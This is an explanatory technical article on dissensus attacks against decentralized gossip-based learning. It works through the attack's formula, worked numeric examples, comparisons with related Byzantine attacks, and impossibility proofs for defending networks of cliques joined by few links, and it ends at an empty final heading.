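# Dissensus Attacks on Decentralized Learning

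## Training a model without a central server

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. The computers, called workers, form a network, each linked to only some of the others, its neighbours. Every worker keeps its own data and its own copy of the model, and the copies stay alike only because neighbours keep averaging them. In a dissensus attack, a few malicious workers send their neighbours models that cancel or reverse the averaging, so groups of honest workers drift towards separate models. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi introduced the attack in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022).

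In the more common arrangement, every worker computes a gradient (the vector of slopes of the model's error with respect to its parameters) and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. With n workers, the server handles n messages a round, and on a slow network the workers have to wait for it. Lian, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (2017) that training can work without a server. Each worker instead exchanges messages only with its neighbours, and in a ring of any size it has just two. In experiments with up to 112 graphics processors, their method ran up to ten times faster than well-optimized server-based versions on networks with low bandwidth or high delay.

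### Gossip averaging

The method is decentralized stochastic gradient descent. In each round a worker draws a small batch of its own data, computes the gradient on it and moves its model a short step against the gradient. It sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it replaces its model by a weighted average:

x_i ← Σ_j W_ij x_j

Here x_i is the list of all parameters of worker i's model, and the sum runs over worker i and its neighbours. The mixing weight W_ij is the share that worker i gives to worker j's model. This last step is called gossip averaging. Lian and colleagues put it before the gradient step and noted that the order does not affect their analysis.

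Each worker's mixing weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Between two honest workers they are also symmetric, W_ij = W_ji, so an exchange changes the two models by equal and opposite amounts and leaves the network average unchanged. He et al. give two ways to set the weights. With equal weights, every link gets 1/(d_max + 1), where d_max is the largest number of neighbours of any worker, and each worker keeps the remainder for its own model. This requires a publicly known d_max, such as the number of connections a Bluetooth device can hold. Metropolis-Hastings weights need only local information. Two neighbours tell each other how many links they have, d_i and d_j, and both use 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1).

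In an example without gradients, three workers in a row, A–B–C, hold the numbers 0, 0 and 9 in place of models. Both recipes give each link a weight of 1/3, so A and C each keep two thirds of their own value and B keeps one third.

| Round | A | B | C | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 3 | 4.33 | 1.19 |

The average is 3 in every row. The consensus distance is the mean squared distance of the workers' values from that average, and it falls towards zero. A's value does not change in the first round, because C's 9 can reach it only through B.

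In real training, gradient steps push the workers' models apart while gossip brings them closer together. Gradient steps push the models apart more when the workers hold different kinds of data. The usual measure of this heterogeneity is ζ², a bound on the mean squared difference between an honest worker's gradient and the average gradient of all honest workers.

### How fast disagreement fades

The spectral gap γ is the minimum fraction by which one round of undisturbed gossip shrinks disagreement, measured as distance rather than squared distance. For the row of three, γ is 1/3. The first round in the table shrinks the distance by more than that, and every later round shrinks it by exactly one third (the squared distance by five ninths). γ is 0 when the network is split into disconnected pieces and 1 when a single round brings every node to the average.

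A second quantity, the algebraic connectivity μ2, depends on the links alone. The Laplacian matrix has each worker's number of links on the diagonal, −1 wherever two workers share a link, and 0 elsewhere. When the graph is connected, μ2 is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of this matrix. μ2 is small when the graph is easy to cut in two. The row of three has μ2 = 1. A direct link between A and C raises it to 3, and gossip then finishes in one round. With equal weights and μ2 no larger than 2, γ = μ2/(d_max + 1).

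In a dumbbell graph of twenty workers, a single link, the bridge, joins two groups of ten. Each group is a clique, meaning that every worker in it is linked to every other. The graph's μ2 is about 0.169 and its d_max is 10, so γ is 0.0154, which matches the figure He and colleagues report. A disagreement between the two cliques therefore takes about 45 rounds to halve, whereas one round would remove it if all twenty workers formed one clique. Counting neighbours would not reveal how slowly the disagreement shrinks, because nearly every worker in the dumbbell has nine.

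When a network contains attackers, both quantities refer to the honest subgraph, the network that remains after removing the attackers and their links. To compute γ, He and colleagues take the weight that each honest worker gave to attackers and add it to the weight on that worker's own model. The result is the speed at which gossip would run if the attackers sent nothing. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) works mainly with μ2 and uses "spectral gap" for a different number, μ2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian.

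### What an attacker can do

In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may depart from the protocol in any way. He and colleagues assume strong Byzantine attackers, which collude and know the training procedure and every honest worker's data and current model. An attacker can send any message it likes, and a different one along each of its links, but it cannot directly alter an honest worker's model or tamper with messages between two honest workers. He and colleagues also assume that the honest subgraph is connected, since otherwise no procedure could train on all the honest data together.

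A single attacker who can send each neighbour a different message is in effect several attackers, one per link, so the share of attackers among the workers is a poor guide to the danger. He et al. instead measure the attacker weight δ_i, the total mixing weight that honest worker i gives to attackers, and δ_max, the largest δ_i among the honest workers.

Suppose a hundred honest workers form a ring and one attacker has a link to each of them, so that every honest worker has three neighbours. Under Metropolis-Hastings weights, the attacker would get a weight of 1/101 from each honest worker if it truthfully reported its hundred links, but it gets 1/4 if it claims to have three. Less than one percent of the network then supplies a quarter of what every honest worker averages. Lying cannot raise its weight above this because, as He and colleagues point out, no neighbour can get more than 1/(d_i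 + 1) from worker i. Conversely, if a hundred attackers are connected to the network only by one link to an honest worker with twenty links, they hold less than 5% of the weight in that worker's average and none in any other honest worker's. The attackers' share of the network matches their share of the weight in honest workers' averages only in special cases, chiefly when all workers are linked to one another with equal weights.

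Gaucher and colleagues use the same threat model and also count weight on links, but their weights need not add up to 1. If every link has weight 1, their measure becomes b, the largest number of attackers next to any honest worker. With equal mixing weights, δ_max = b/(d_max + 1). Both figures describe only the most exposed honest worker, so they are the same whether one honest worker is that exposed or all of them are. For their own results, He and colleagues suspect that some average of the δ_i could replace δ_max, but they have not proved it.

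### Rules for combining models

The weighted mean offers no protection against an attacker. If an honest worker holds the value 2 and receives 1, 3 and 4 from other honest workers and 1,000 from an attacker, the equally weighted mean of the five values is 202. The attacker could have produced any other mean by sending a different value. Several other aggregation rules limit the damage.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which here gives 3. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Here it drops the 1 and the 1,000 and also gives 3. The geometric median treats each model as a single point and picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the models received.

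In clipping, a worker takes the difference between each received model and its own, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and moves its own model by the average of the results. With τ = 1 and a worker at 2, received values of 4 and 1,000 both count as 3, and the worker moves to 2.4. He and colleagues built their defence, ClippedGossip, on this rule. They object that the medians and the trimmed mean treat the worker's own model like any other, although it is the only one the worker has reason to trust. A drawback of clipping is that it also shortens the differences from honest workers whose models are far away.

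### Why the average of two networks can fail

If attackers split a network into two groups, the damage is limited for some kinds of model. Linear and logistic regression have convex loss functions, so the loss of the average of two models is never higher than the average of their losses. Averaging the two groups' models at the end would therefore give a model at least as good as the worse of the two.

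Neural networks have no such guarantee, as a small example shows. A network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. Swapping the two hidden units changes the input weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes |x|. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both input weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

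Larger networks have many more such rearrangements. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), put the number for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, at about 10 to the power 55,109. Rescaling the weights also causes trouble. If the input weights in the small network above are multiplied by 100 and the output weights divided by 100, it still computes |x|, but its average with the original computes about 25.5|x|. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this kind of rescaling can make the loss between two good solutions arbitrarily large, but the proof doesn't show that training tends to find such solutions.

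In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images, then averaged each pair's parameters. The averaged network was much worse than either original when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both when they had started from the same ones.

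Starting from the same weights is not enough to ensure that larger networks can be averaged after training separately. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained two copies of an untrained network on the same data in different random orders, then averaged their weights in varying proportions. For every network except the smallest, a digit recognizer, the error of these averages rose to the level of random guessing. When the copies were instead split from a single network that had already been partly trained, they could be averaged with almost no increase in error. This required the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the first 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. An attack that separates two groups of workers from the first round therefore has the best chance of leaving them with models that perform badly when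 averaged.

*Initialisation and Network Effects in Decentralised Federated Learning* (2024) argues that one cannot assume all workers will agree on identical starting values in a very large network without a server.

Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the hidden units of one network to match another's. They could then average two very wide ResNets, trained independently on CIFAR-10, without the loss rising anywhere on the straight line between their weights. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, in *BUMP* (2026), still find large rises after reordering for ResNet-20 at its normal width and at twice that width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening the networks steadily improves the averaged model even without reordering. Plain gossip does not reorder units, so averaging independently trained networks of ordinary width remains a problem.

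In normal operation, even a little contact between workers during training can keep the average of their models useful. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 16 workers with very different shares of CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Without any communication, the average of the 16 models had an accuracy close to zero. In a second run, each worker contacted one random peer with a probability of 0.2 per round. The individual models were hardly better than before and never reached consensus, but their average was clearly more accurate than they were throughout training.

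One can test whether a network has split by comparing the global average, which is the average of all honest workers' models, with the average within each clique. If the clique averages perform well and the global average performs poorly, the cliques have settled on incompatible models. The test can miss a milder failure, because models that disagree may still have a good average. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who only slows gossip may not hurt the global average much, but in their study peers were drawn at random from the whole network and none was hostile.

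## How the dissensus attack works

In plain gossip, a worker moves its model by a weighted sum of the differences between its neighbours' models and its own. The honest neighbours' part of that sum is the honest pull on worker i:

P_i = Σ_k W_ik (x_k − x_i)

The sum runs over worker i's honest neighbours k. A dissensus attacker works out this pull and sends worker i a model on the opposite side of worker i's own. In the definition that He and colleagues give, the message is

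x_i − ε P_i / δ_i

where δ_i is the attacker weight at worker i and ε is the attack strength. Every attacker next to worker i sends it this same model. Other workers receive different models, computed from the honest pull on each of them.

Dividing by δ_i makes the attack exact. Worker i takes the difference between the attackers' model and its own, −ε P_i / δ_i, and multiplies it by the attackers' total weight δ_i, which leaves −ε P_i. Adding the honest pull gives worker i's new model:

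x_i + P_i − ε P_i = x_i + (1 − ε) P_i

At ε = 0, the attackers return the worker's own model to it, and gossip runs undisturbed. Between 0 and 1, the worker still moves towards its honest neighbours, but more slowly. At 1, it does not move at all, as if it had no neighbours, which is the first half of Proposition IV of He et al. Above 1, the worker moves away from its honest neighbours.

The appendix to their paper repeats the definition with a different denominator, the total weight of worker i's honest neighbours. This is probably a misprint, because the proof of Proposition IV uses the first version, and with the appendix's denominator, ε = 1 would stop a worker only if its attackers and its honest neighbours had equal total weight.

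He et al. note that a small ε keeps the message close to the worker's own model, where it is hard to detect, while a large ε pulls the worker further from consensus. They set ε to 1.5 in their training experiments.

They also write that the attack requires an omniscient attacker. The formula requires only worker i's model, the models of its honest neighbours and the weights on its links. But the attacker must know these models before it sends its own message in the same round, and some of them belong to workers it has no link with.

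### One attacker at the bridge

In a simple example, a bridge joins two cliques of five honest workers, A and B. Every worker in A holds 0 and every worker in B holds 1. A single attacker has links to the two workers at the ends of the bridge. Each of these bridge workers then has six neighbours: four in its own clique, the other bridge worker and the attacker. With equal weights, every link has weight 1/7.

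A's bridge worker has the same value as its four neighbours in A, so the only honest pull on it comes from B's bridge worker and equals 1/7. The attacker's weight is also 1/7, so at ε = 1 the attacker sends −1 to A's bridge worker and, by the same calculation, 2 to B's. Because −1 is as far below 0 as the honest 1 is above it, the two pulls cancel and A's bridge worker stays at 0. B's stays at 1 for the same reason. The other eight workers don't move either, because all their neighbours have the same value as they do. The cliques remain at 0 and 1 for as long as the attack lasts.

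At ε = 1.5 the attacker sends −1.5 and 2.5, and the bridge workers move apart, to −1/14 and 15/14. In the next round, the bridge workers' values differ from those of their own cliques as well as from each other. The attacker reverses the pull from both differences, so its messages grow more extreme. The table shows the values in clique A, and those in clique B are their mirror image around 0.5.

| Attack strength ε | First message to A's bridge worker | Bridge worker after 1 round | Bridge worker after 10 rounds | Rest of A after 10 rounds |
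|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.07 | −4.48 | −1.15 |

In the last row, the gap between the two bridge workers eventually grows by about a third per round. Nothing in plain gossip stops this, but in training, the gradient steps would work against it once the models became bad enough.

An attack at half strength (ε = 0.5) slows gossip only slightly. The disagreement between the cliques eventually halves every 18 rounds, compared with every 16 without an attack. The bridge workers' values change more slowly, but they still settle between those of the two cliques, and the workers still pass values between the cliques. To halve the speed of gossip at this strength, the attackers would need links to all ten honest workers.

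At ε = 1 the attack cancels the pull on the bridge worker from both its own clique and across the bridge. Averaging then no longer changes the bridge worker's model, but its neighbours in the clique still average with it. In training, the bridge worker would learn only from its own data and would keep drawing the rest of its clique towards its model. The attacker can thus influence workers it has no link to.

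He and colleagues point out that attackers who can choose their targets may spread out or concentrate on the minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal splits the network. In a dumbbell graph, the minimum cut is the bridge, so one attacker with two links can cover it.

### Less weight needs a more distant message

*Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* (2022) points out that, under plain gossip, attackers with any nonzero weight can steer a worker's weighted average to any value and so prevent agreement. With little weight, though, they have to send extreme values. A dissensus message lies at distance ε|P_i|/δ_i from the worker's own model. If the attacker's links in the example weighed 1/70 and the honest links still weighed 1/7, the attacker would have to send −10 and 11 to hold the bridge workers in place. Two attackers at each bridge worker, with links weighted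 the same as the honest ones, could do it with −0.5 and 1.5.

Whether a message stands out also depends on what the honest neighbours send. At ε = 1, the attacker's −1 is as far from the model of A's bridge worker as the 1 that the honest worker across the bridge sends. A rule that filters models only by their distance from the worker's own therefore cannot reject the attacker's message without also rejecting the honest one.

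Clipping has the same problem. With any radius τ up to 1, the bridge worker shortens both differences to length τ, and they cancel. This also happens at ε = 1.5, so clipping prevents the reversal, but the worker still does not move. A radius between 1 and 1.5 would leave the honest difference unchanged and let the attacker push the worker slightly backwards.

The method in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2020) also limits attackers. Each worker uses only the sign of its difference from each neighbour, so every neighbour moves a parameter by the same amount, however distant its model is. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending an extreme value. But an attacker next to A's bridge worker can still offset the neighbour across the bridge by sending any value below 0.

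### Fully connected networks

The second half of Proposition IV states that when every worker is linked to every other, gossip reaches the correct consensus despite the attack. He and colleagues conclude that dissensus is unique to decentralized training and has no effect on training with a server. To prove the proposition, they sum the changes that the attackers cause, −ε P_i, over all honest workers. Because the weights between honest workers are symmetric, the two terms for each pair cancel, and the average of the honest models does not change.

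This argument holds on any graph with symmetric weights, even if the graph is not fully connected, provided that ε is the same at every honest worker. The workers can disagree even when their average is unchanged.

Suppose three honest workers and one attacker are all linked to one another with weights of 1/4, and the honest workers hold 0, 0 and 3. At ε = 1, the attacker sends −3 to each of the first two and 9 to the third. The first two compute (0 + 0 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0, and the third computes (0 + 0 + 3 + 9)/4 = 3. The honest average is still 1, but no worker reaches it while the attack continues. The first half of the proposition implies this, because it applies to every graph.

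A server, by contrast, computes one average and returns it to every worker, so the workers agree whatever the attacker sends. The attacker can also send only one message. If it sent the mean of its three messages, which is 1, the server would compute the correct average. The conclusion of He and colleagues therefore holds for a server, but not for a fully connected network in which an attacker can send each neighbour a different model.

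The condition that ε be the same everywhere also matters. In the bridge example, the attacker could hold A's bridge worker at 0 with ε = 1 and leave B's alone with ε = 0. A's bridge worker would never move, and all the others would gradually approach its value, so the network would agree on 0 instead of 0.5.

Full connection makes the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice. If all ten honest workers in the bridge example had links to one another, each worker at 0 would have five honest neighbours at 1. To stop the averaging, the attacker would need ten links instead of two and would have to send −5 and 6 instead of −1 and 2.

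### Earlier attacks

He and colleagues based dissensus partly on inner product manipulation, an attack that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2019 for training with a server. In that attack, all attackers send the same vector, which is the average honest gradient multiplied by −ε. If ε is small, the server's defence may accept the vector as a normal gradient. Without a server, attackers may have different honest neighbours, workers exchange models instead of gradients, and no one computes a global average. Dissensus reverses the pull that each worker's honest neighbours exert on it, instead of reversing the average gradient.

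Gaucher and colleagues transfer inner product manipulation more directly, under the name Fall of Empires. Their attacker subtracts a multiple of the average honest model from the targeted worker's model. In the bridge example that average is 0.5, so the attacker pushes both bridge workers down. The attack shifts all the models in a common direction, whereas dissensus pushes the two cliques in opposite directions.

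A Little Is Enough, or ALIE, is another attack from 2019, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg. The attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter among the honest models, then send the mean minus z standard deviations. They choose z so that some honest models lie further from the mean than the forged one, enough to form a majority together with the attackers. A defence that trusts the majority may then accept the forgery. With 12 attackers among 50 workers, z is about 0.34. In the bridge example, with one attacker among eleven workers, z is 0, so the attacker would send each bridge worker the mean of its honest neighbours' models. That would bring the cliques together slightly faster than gossip without an attack.

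The zero-sum attack is the one most similar to dissensus. He and colleagues credit it to a 2020 conference paper by Peng and Ling, an earlier version of their article with Li. The attackers next to worker i add up the models of its honest neighbours, and each sends the worker an equal share of the negative of that sum, so that all the models it receives add up to zero. *Prox-DBRO-VR* (2023) uses this attack and three simpler ones to test defences on a digit-recognition task.

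He et al. describe the attack both as leaving a worker to train alone and as pulling its model to zero. The second description is correct under plain gossip with equal weights, because the neighbours' contributions cancel and the worker keeps only its own model multiplied by its weight on itself, which is less than 1. If the attackers reach every honest worker, all the models shrink towards zero and so does the consensus distance, so a low consensus distance would not show that training was going well.

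The next table compares the attacks after one round of the bridge example. For inner product manipulation, the table uses Gaucher and colleagues' version, with twice the average subtracted.

| Attack | Sent to A's bridge worker (at 0) | Sent to B's bridge worker (at 1) | Their next values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (own model returned) | 0 | 1 | 0.14 and 0.86 |
| Dissensus, ε = 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
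| Zero-sum | −1 | −4 | 0 and 0.14 |
| Inner product manipulation | −1 | 0 | 0 and 0.71 |
| ALIE, z = 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.17 and 0.83 |

Only dissensus keeps the two bridge workers as far apart as they were. It is also less conspicuous than the zero-sum attack, which depends on where zero lies. If the cliques held 100 and 101 instead of 0 and 1, a dissensus attacker would send 99 and 102, while a zero-sum attacker would send −501 and −504. He and colleagues call this the main difference between the two attacks. They add that dissensus, unlike the zero-sum attack, takes the mixing weights into account and has an adjustable strength.

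### Planning more than one round ahead

Gaucher and colleagues arrive at dissensus by a different route, as the solution to an optimization problem. They write one round of gossip under attack as

X_next = X − η L X + η E

Here X contains the models of all honest workers, one per row, and L is the weighted Laplacian of the honest subgraph. The step size η sets how far a round of gossip moves the models, and E contains the attackers' push on each worker. Disagreement is measured as the sum, over all honest links, of the link's weight times the squared difference between the models at its two ends. Unlike the consensus distance, this measure counts only pairs of workers that share a link.

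The attackers want the disagreement to be as large as possible after the round. When η is small, the part of it that they can influence is approximately

2η Σ_i ⟨(L X)_i, E_i⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product of two vectors. For pushes of a given length, this sum is largest when the push on each worker points in the same direction as (L X)_i. Written out, (L X)_i is Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j), the exact opposite of the honest pull. Dissensus is therefore the best direction of attack for an attacker who cares only about the next round.

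Gaucher and colleagues call this short-sighted, because gossip usually runs for many rounds. Splitting the disagreement into the eigenvectors of L gives patterns that fade at different speeds. One round of gossip multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ, so patterns with large eigenvalues fade fastest. Dissensus pushes on each pattern in proportion to μ, so it pushes hardest on the patterns that gossip would soon remove anyway.

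In the honest subgraph of the bridge example, the eigenvalues range from 0.298 to 6.70 when each link counts as 1. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is mostly disagreement between the two bridge workers. With link weights of 1/7, gossip without an attack removes 96% of this pattern in one round. The pattern with the smallest eigenvalue is the gap between the two cliques, and gossip removes about 4% of it per round. If the two patterns were equally large, dissensus would push 22 times harder on the first.

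The attack that Gaucher and colleagues propose instead, Spectral Heterogeneity, maximizes the disagreement that remains s rounds later. In this calculation, each pattern counts in proportion to μ(1 − ημ)^(2s+1). As s grows, the factor shrinks fastest for the patterns that fade quickly, until only the slowest one matters. Its eigenvalue is μ2, the algebraic connectivity, and its eigenvector is known as the Fiedler vector. The attackers' push on worker i is then a multiple of

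e_i Σ_k e_k x_k

where e_i is worker i's entry in the Fiedler vector and the sum runs over all honest workers. The sum measures how strongly the network is already split along this pattern, and it is the same for everyone. The sign of e_i decides which way the attackers push worker i. Those signs are also a standard tool for dividing a graph into two parts with few links between them, so the attack drives the network apart roughly at its weakest cut.

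In the bridge example, the Fiedler vector's entries are −0.33 for each of the four inner workers of A and −0.23 for A's bridge worker. The entries for B are the same but positive. If attackers had links to all ten honest workers, Spectral Heterogeneity would push every worker in A down and every worker in B up, with the strongest push on the inner workers. Dissensus would at first push only the two bridge workers, because the others have no pull from honest neighbors for it to reverse. If an attacker had links only to the bridge workers, both attacks would push them in the same directions in the first round.

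The difference is smaller in the Two Worlds graph, which Gaucher and colleagues use in many of their experiments. This graph has two cliques of honest workers, and each worker also has k links to the other clique. As long as the workers within each clique agree, both attacks push one whole clique up and the other down. The attacks differ once workers within a clique disagree, because dissensus then uses part of its push on differences that gossip within the clique would soon remove.

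The derivation fixes the direction of the push but not its length. Gaucher and colleagues set the length separately for each honest worker, searching for the value that moves the output of the worker's aggregation rule furthest from the honest neighbours' true sum. They do this because a rule that discards outliers would drop a message that was too extreme, and the attack would have no effect. Their version of dissensus therefore uses the direction that He and colleagues defined, but has no fixed ε. In one of their training experiments, the Spectral Heterogeneity attack disrupted three of the four defences more than dissensus did.

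However, Spectral Heterogeneity attackers need to know the whole honest subgraph to compute the Fiedler vector, and every honest worker's current model to compute the sum. A dissensus attacker needs only the models and link weights around the workers it attacks.

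## Proofs that cliques joined by few links cannot be defended

Two proofs set limits on defense that hold for every possible aggregation rule. Both use networks of cliques joined by few links, where attackers can do far more harm than you would expect from the number of their links. A better rule might defeat the dissensus attack, but that attack is only one way of keeping two cliques apart.

### Why honest neighbours do not help at the bridge

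As in the earlier bridge example, once the workers in a clique agree, the only honest pull on their bridge worker comes from across the bridge. An attacker with a link of the same weight to that worker can cancel this pull, however many honest workers the clique has.

Even without an attack, the bridge also limits how fast the cliques can agree. Averaging within a clique does not change the clique's average. With n workers in each clique and equal weights of 1/(n + 1), one round therefore moves a clique's average by 1/(n(n + 1)) of the difference between the two bridge workers' values, or 1/110 for cliques of ten.

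The algebraic connectivity μ2 gives an exact measure of this bottleneck. In the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly, the inner workers of one clique have the value 1 and its bridge worker has a slightly smaller value s, while the other clique has −1 and −s. The pattern is an eigenvector of the Laplacian if, at every worker, the differences from its neighbours add up to μ times its own value:

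Inner workers: 1 − s = μ

Bridge workers: (n + 1)s − (n − 1) = μs

Replacing s with 1 − μ in the equation for bridge workers gives

μ² − (n + 2)μ + 2 = 0

The smaller solution is μ2, which is 0.169 for n = 10, as given earlier. For large cliques, μ2 is close to 2/n and the spectral gap is close to 2/n², so doubling the size of the cliques roughly quadruples the time they take to agree.

The next table gives these figures for four sizes. The last two columns add one attacker with a link to each bridge worker, which lowers the equal weights to 1/(n + 2).

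| Workers per clique | μ2 | γ | Rounds to halve the disagreement | Attacker's share of all links | Attacker weight at each bridge worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.298 | 0.0497 | 14 | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.0154 | 45 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 0.0385 | 0.00075 | 918 | 0.08% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.0196 | 0.00019 | 3,569 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

(In the earlier bridge example, cliques of five took 16 rounds instead of 14 because the attacker's links had lowered the weight of every link from 1/6 to 1/7.)

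Adding honest workers to the cliques does not protect the network. As the cliques grow, the attacker's share of the links falls towards zero, but its link to each bridge worker still has as much weight as the bridge.

Even a weak attacker can do a lot of damage at a bridge. Suppose a defence lets the attacker move each bridge worker by at most a distance p per round. In a dumbbell with cliques of ten, an attacker that keeps pushing the two bridge workers in opposite directions eventually holds all twenty workers 6p from their average. The exchange across the bridge offsets the push only at that distance. If all twenty honest workers had links to one another, the same push would displace only the two workers being pushed, by 1.05p each. The consensus distance is more than 300 times as large in the dumbbell. In a dumbbell with cliques of a hundred, the displacement would be 51p.

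### An attacker that simulates a clique

Theorem II of He and colleagues is an impossibility result based on this weakness. The network has two cliques of n honest workers each, A and B, joined by a bridge, and one attacker with a link to each clique. Each honest worker holds 0 or 1, and the workers must find the average of all honest values. Every worker in A holds 0.

The attacker pretends to belong to a third clique whose other members it simulates. It gives these simulated workers the value that B does not hold.

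| | Clique A | Clique B | Imaginary clique | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In both worlds, A has one link to a clique that seems to hold 0 and one to a clique that seems to hold 1. A's workers do not know which link leads to the attacker. They receive the same messages in both worlds, so any procedure gives them the same result in both. The correct result is 0 in World 1 and 0.5 in World 2, so the best compromise is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in each. Neither larger cliques nor more rounds of communication reduce this error.

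The attacker can make its imaginary workers follow the procedure exactly as honest ones would, so checking their behaviour would not expose them. Knowing the size of the network would not help much either, because the workers in A could tell that one of the cliques was fake, but not which one.

The proof depends on the attacker being able to invent workers. If every worker had a digital signature that all the others knew, A could recognize the members of B, and a single attacker could not sign for a whole clique. He et al. discuss such schemes but reject them for general networks, because every worker would need a unique identifier known to all the others, and communication would grow with the square of the number of workers.

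The proof also assumes that A cannot check B's values for itself. In training, this is realistic when the cliques hold different kinds of data. For example, workers that have only images of the digits 0 to 4 cannot test how well a model recognizes 5 to 9. If all workers had the same kind of data, they could test each model they received on their own examples. He and colleagues mention a defence by Guo and colleagues that does this, but object that it works only when workers have the same kind of data. In that case, however, a clique needs the other less, because its own data would be enough to train a good model.

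He et al. put the attacker's influence in this network at δ = O(1/n²), so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows. This is correct for the attacker's share of the links, which is 2 out of n(n − 1) + 3. But δ_max, the attacker weight at the most exposed honest worker, is 1/(n + 2). The theorem holds either way, though comparing it with a guarantee stated in terms of δ_max requires the δ_max figure, which for cliques of a hundred is 1% instead of 0.02%.

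### Three cliques, one of them hostile

Gaucher and colleagues prove a limit without using imaginary workers. An algorithm meets their criterion if it always reduces the honest workers' mean squared distance from their original average to at most a fixed fraction r < 1 of its initial value. The algorithm may use any number of rounds and any aggregation rule.

Their network has three cliques, C1, C2 and C3, of m workers each. Every worker also has links to k workers in each of the other two cliques. All the workers in one clique are attackers, and the honest workers do not know which clique it is.

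Suppose all workers in C1 hold the value x. Those in C2 report x too, while those in C3 report a different value, y. If C3 is the hostile clique, all honest workers already agree on x. Their distance from the average is zero and has to stay zero, so C1 must keep x. If C2 is the hostile clique, the workers in C1 receive the same messages, so they must again keep x, even though C3 holds y and the correct average is halfway between x and y. A clique therefore has to keep its value whenever one of the other two cliques reports the same value.

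The attackers can exploit this rule by confirming the values of both honest cliques. Suppose C3 is hostile, C1 holds x and C2 holds y. The attackers report x to C1 and y to C2. Each honest clique receives its own value from C3, so it keeps that value. Since no honest worker changes its value, the distance from the average does not shrink and the algorithm fails the test.

This attack would be harmless under plain gossip, because sending a worker its own value is the same as dissensus with ε = 0. It works here because the algorithm is robust. The workers in C1 must be prepared to ignore C3 in case it is lying, so they also ignore it when it is honest.

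Real models never agree exactly, so an algorithm could let workers move a little even when their neighbours confirm their value. This would not help much, because if the workers in C1 moved some distance towards y, they would be wrong by that distance whenever C3 was lying. The example from He and colleagues involves the same trade-off.

Comparing messages would not solve the problem either. If C2 told C1 that the attackers had reported y, the workers in C1 could not tell whether C2 or C3 was lying. Digital signatures would let honest workers prove that the attackers had contradicted themselves, but the proof assumes that messages are unsigned.

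A single attacker at a bridge could use the same trick by simulating one clique that agrees with A and another that agrees with B. Any algorithm that makes no changes to workers when all the honest ones agree could then leave the two cliques in permanent disagreement.

### The limit in terms of μ2 and b

To state the result for networks in general, Gaucher and colleagues calculate μ2 for the three-clique network. Removing the attackers leaves a Two Worlds graph. If workers in one clique hold 1 and those in the other hold −1, each worker differs only from its k neighbours in the other clique, and each difference is twice the worker's own value. The differences sum to 2k times that value, so 2k is an eigenvalue of the Laplacian.

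The eigenvalue 2k is also the smallest non-zero one. Apart from 0 and 2k, every eigenvalue equals k + m plus or minus a number no larger than m − k, so none is below 2k and μ2 = 2k. Every honest worker has k attackers as neighbors, so the unit-weight attacker count b is k, and 2b = μ2.

Gaucher and colleagues conclude that no guarantee based only on μ2 and b can hold once 2b reaches μ2. The size of the cliques does not matter. For example, with k = 1 and cliques of a thousand, no algorithm can pass the test, even though every honest worker has a thousand honest neighbours and only one attacking neighbour.

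In a Two Worlds graph, the limit means that each worker must have fewer attacking neighbours than links to the other clique. The same comparison applies at the bridge of a dumbbell, and in both graphs the number of honest neighbours within the clique does not matter.

The limit is much stricter for the dumbbell, whose μ2 is always below 1. One attacker next to an honest worker gives b = 1, which exceeds the limit. If links can have different weights, b becomes the total weight of the attackers' links. For cliques of ten, a guarantee based on μ2 could cover an attacker only if its link had less than 8.5% of the weight of an honest link.

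The two proofs assume different kinds of attackers. In the proof by He and colleagues, one attacker linked to two honest workers is enough, but it has to pose as a whole clique. In the three-clique network, attackers make up a third of all workers, and every honest worker is linked to some of them. Each of these attackers is a real machine, so a register of workers would not exclude it.

### The one-third limit

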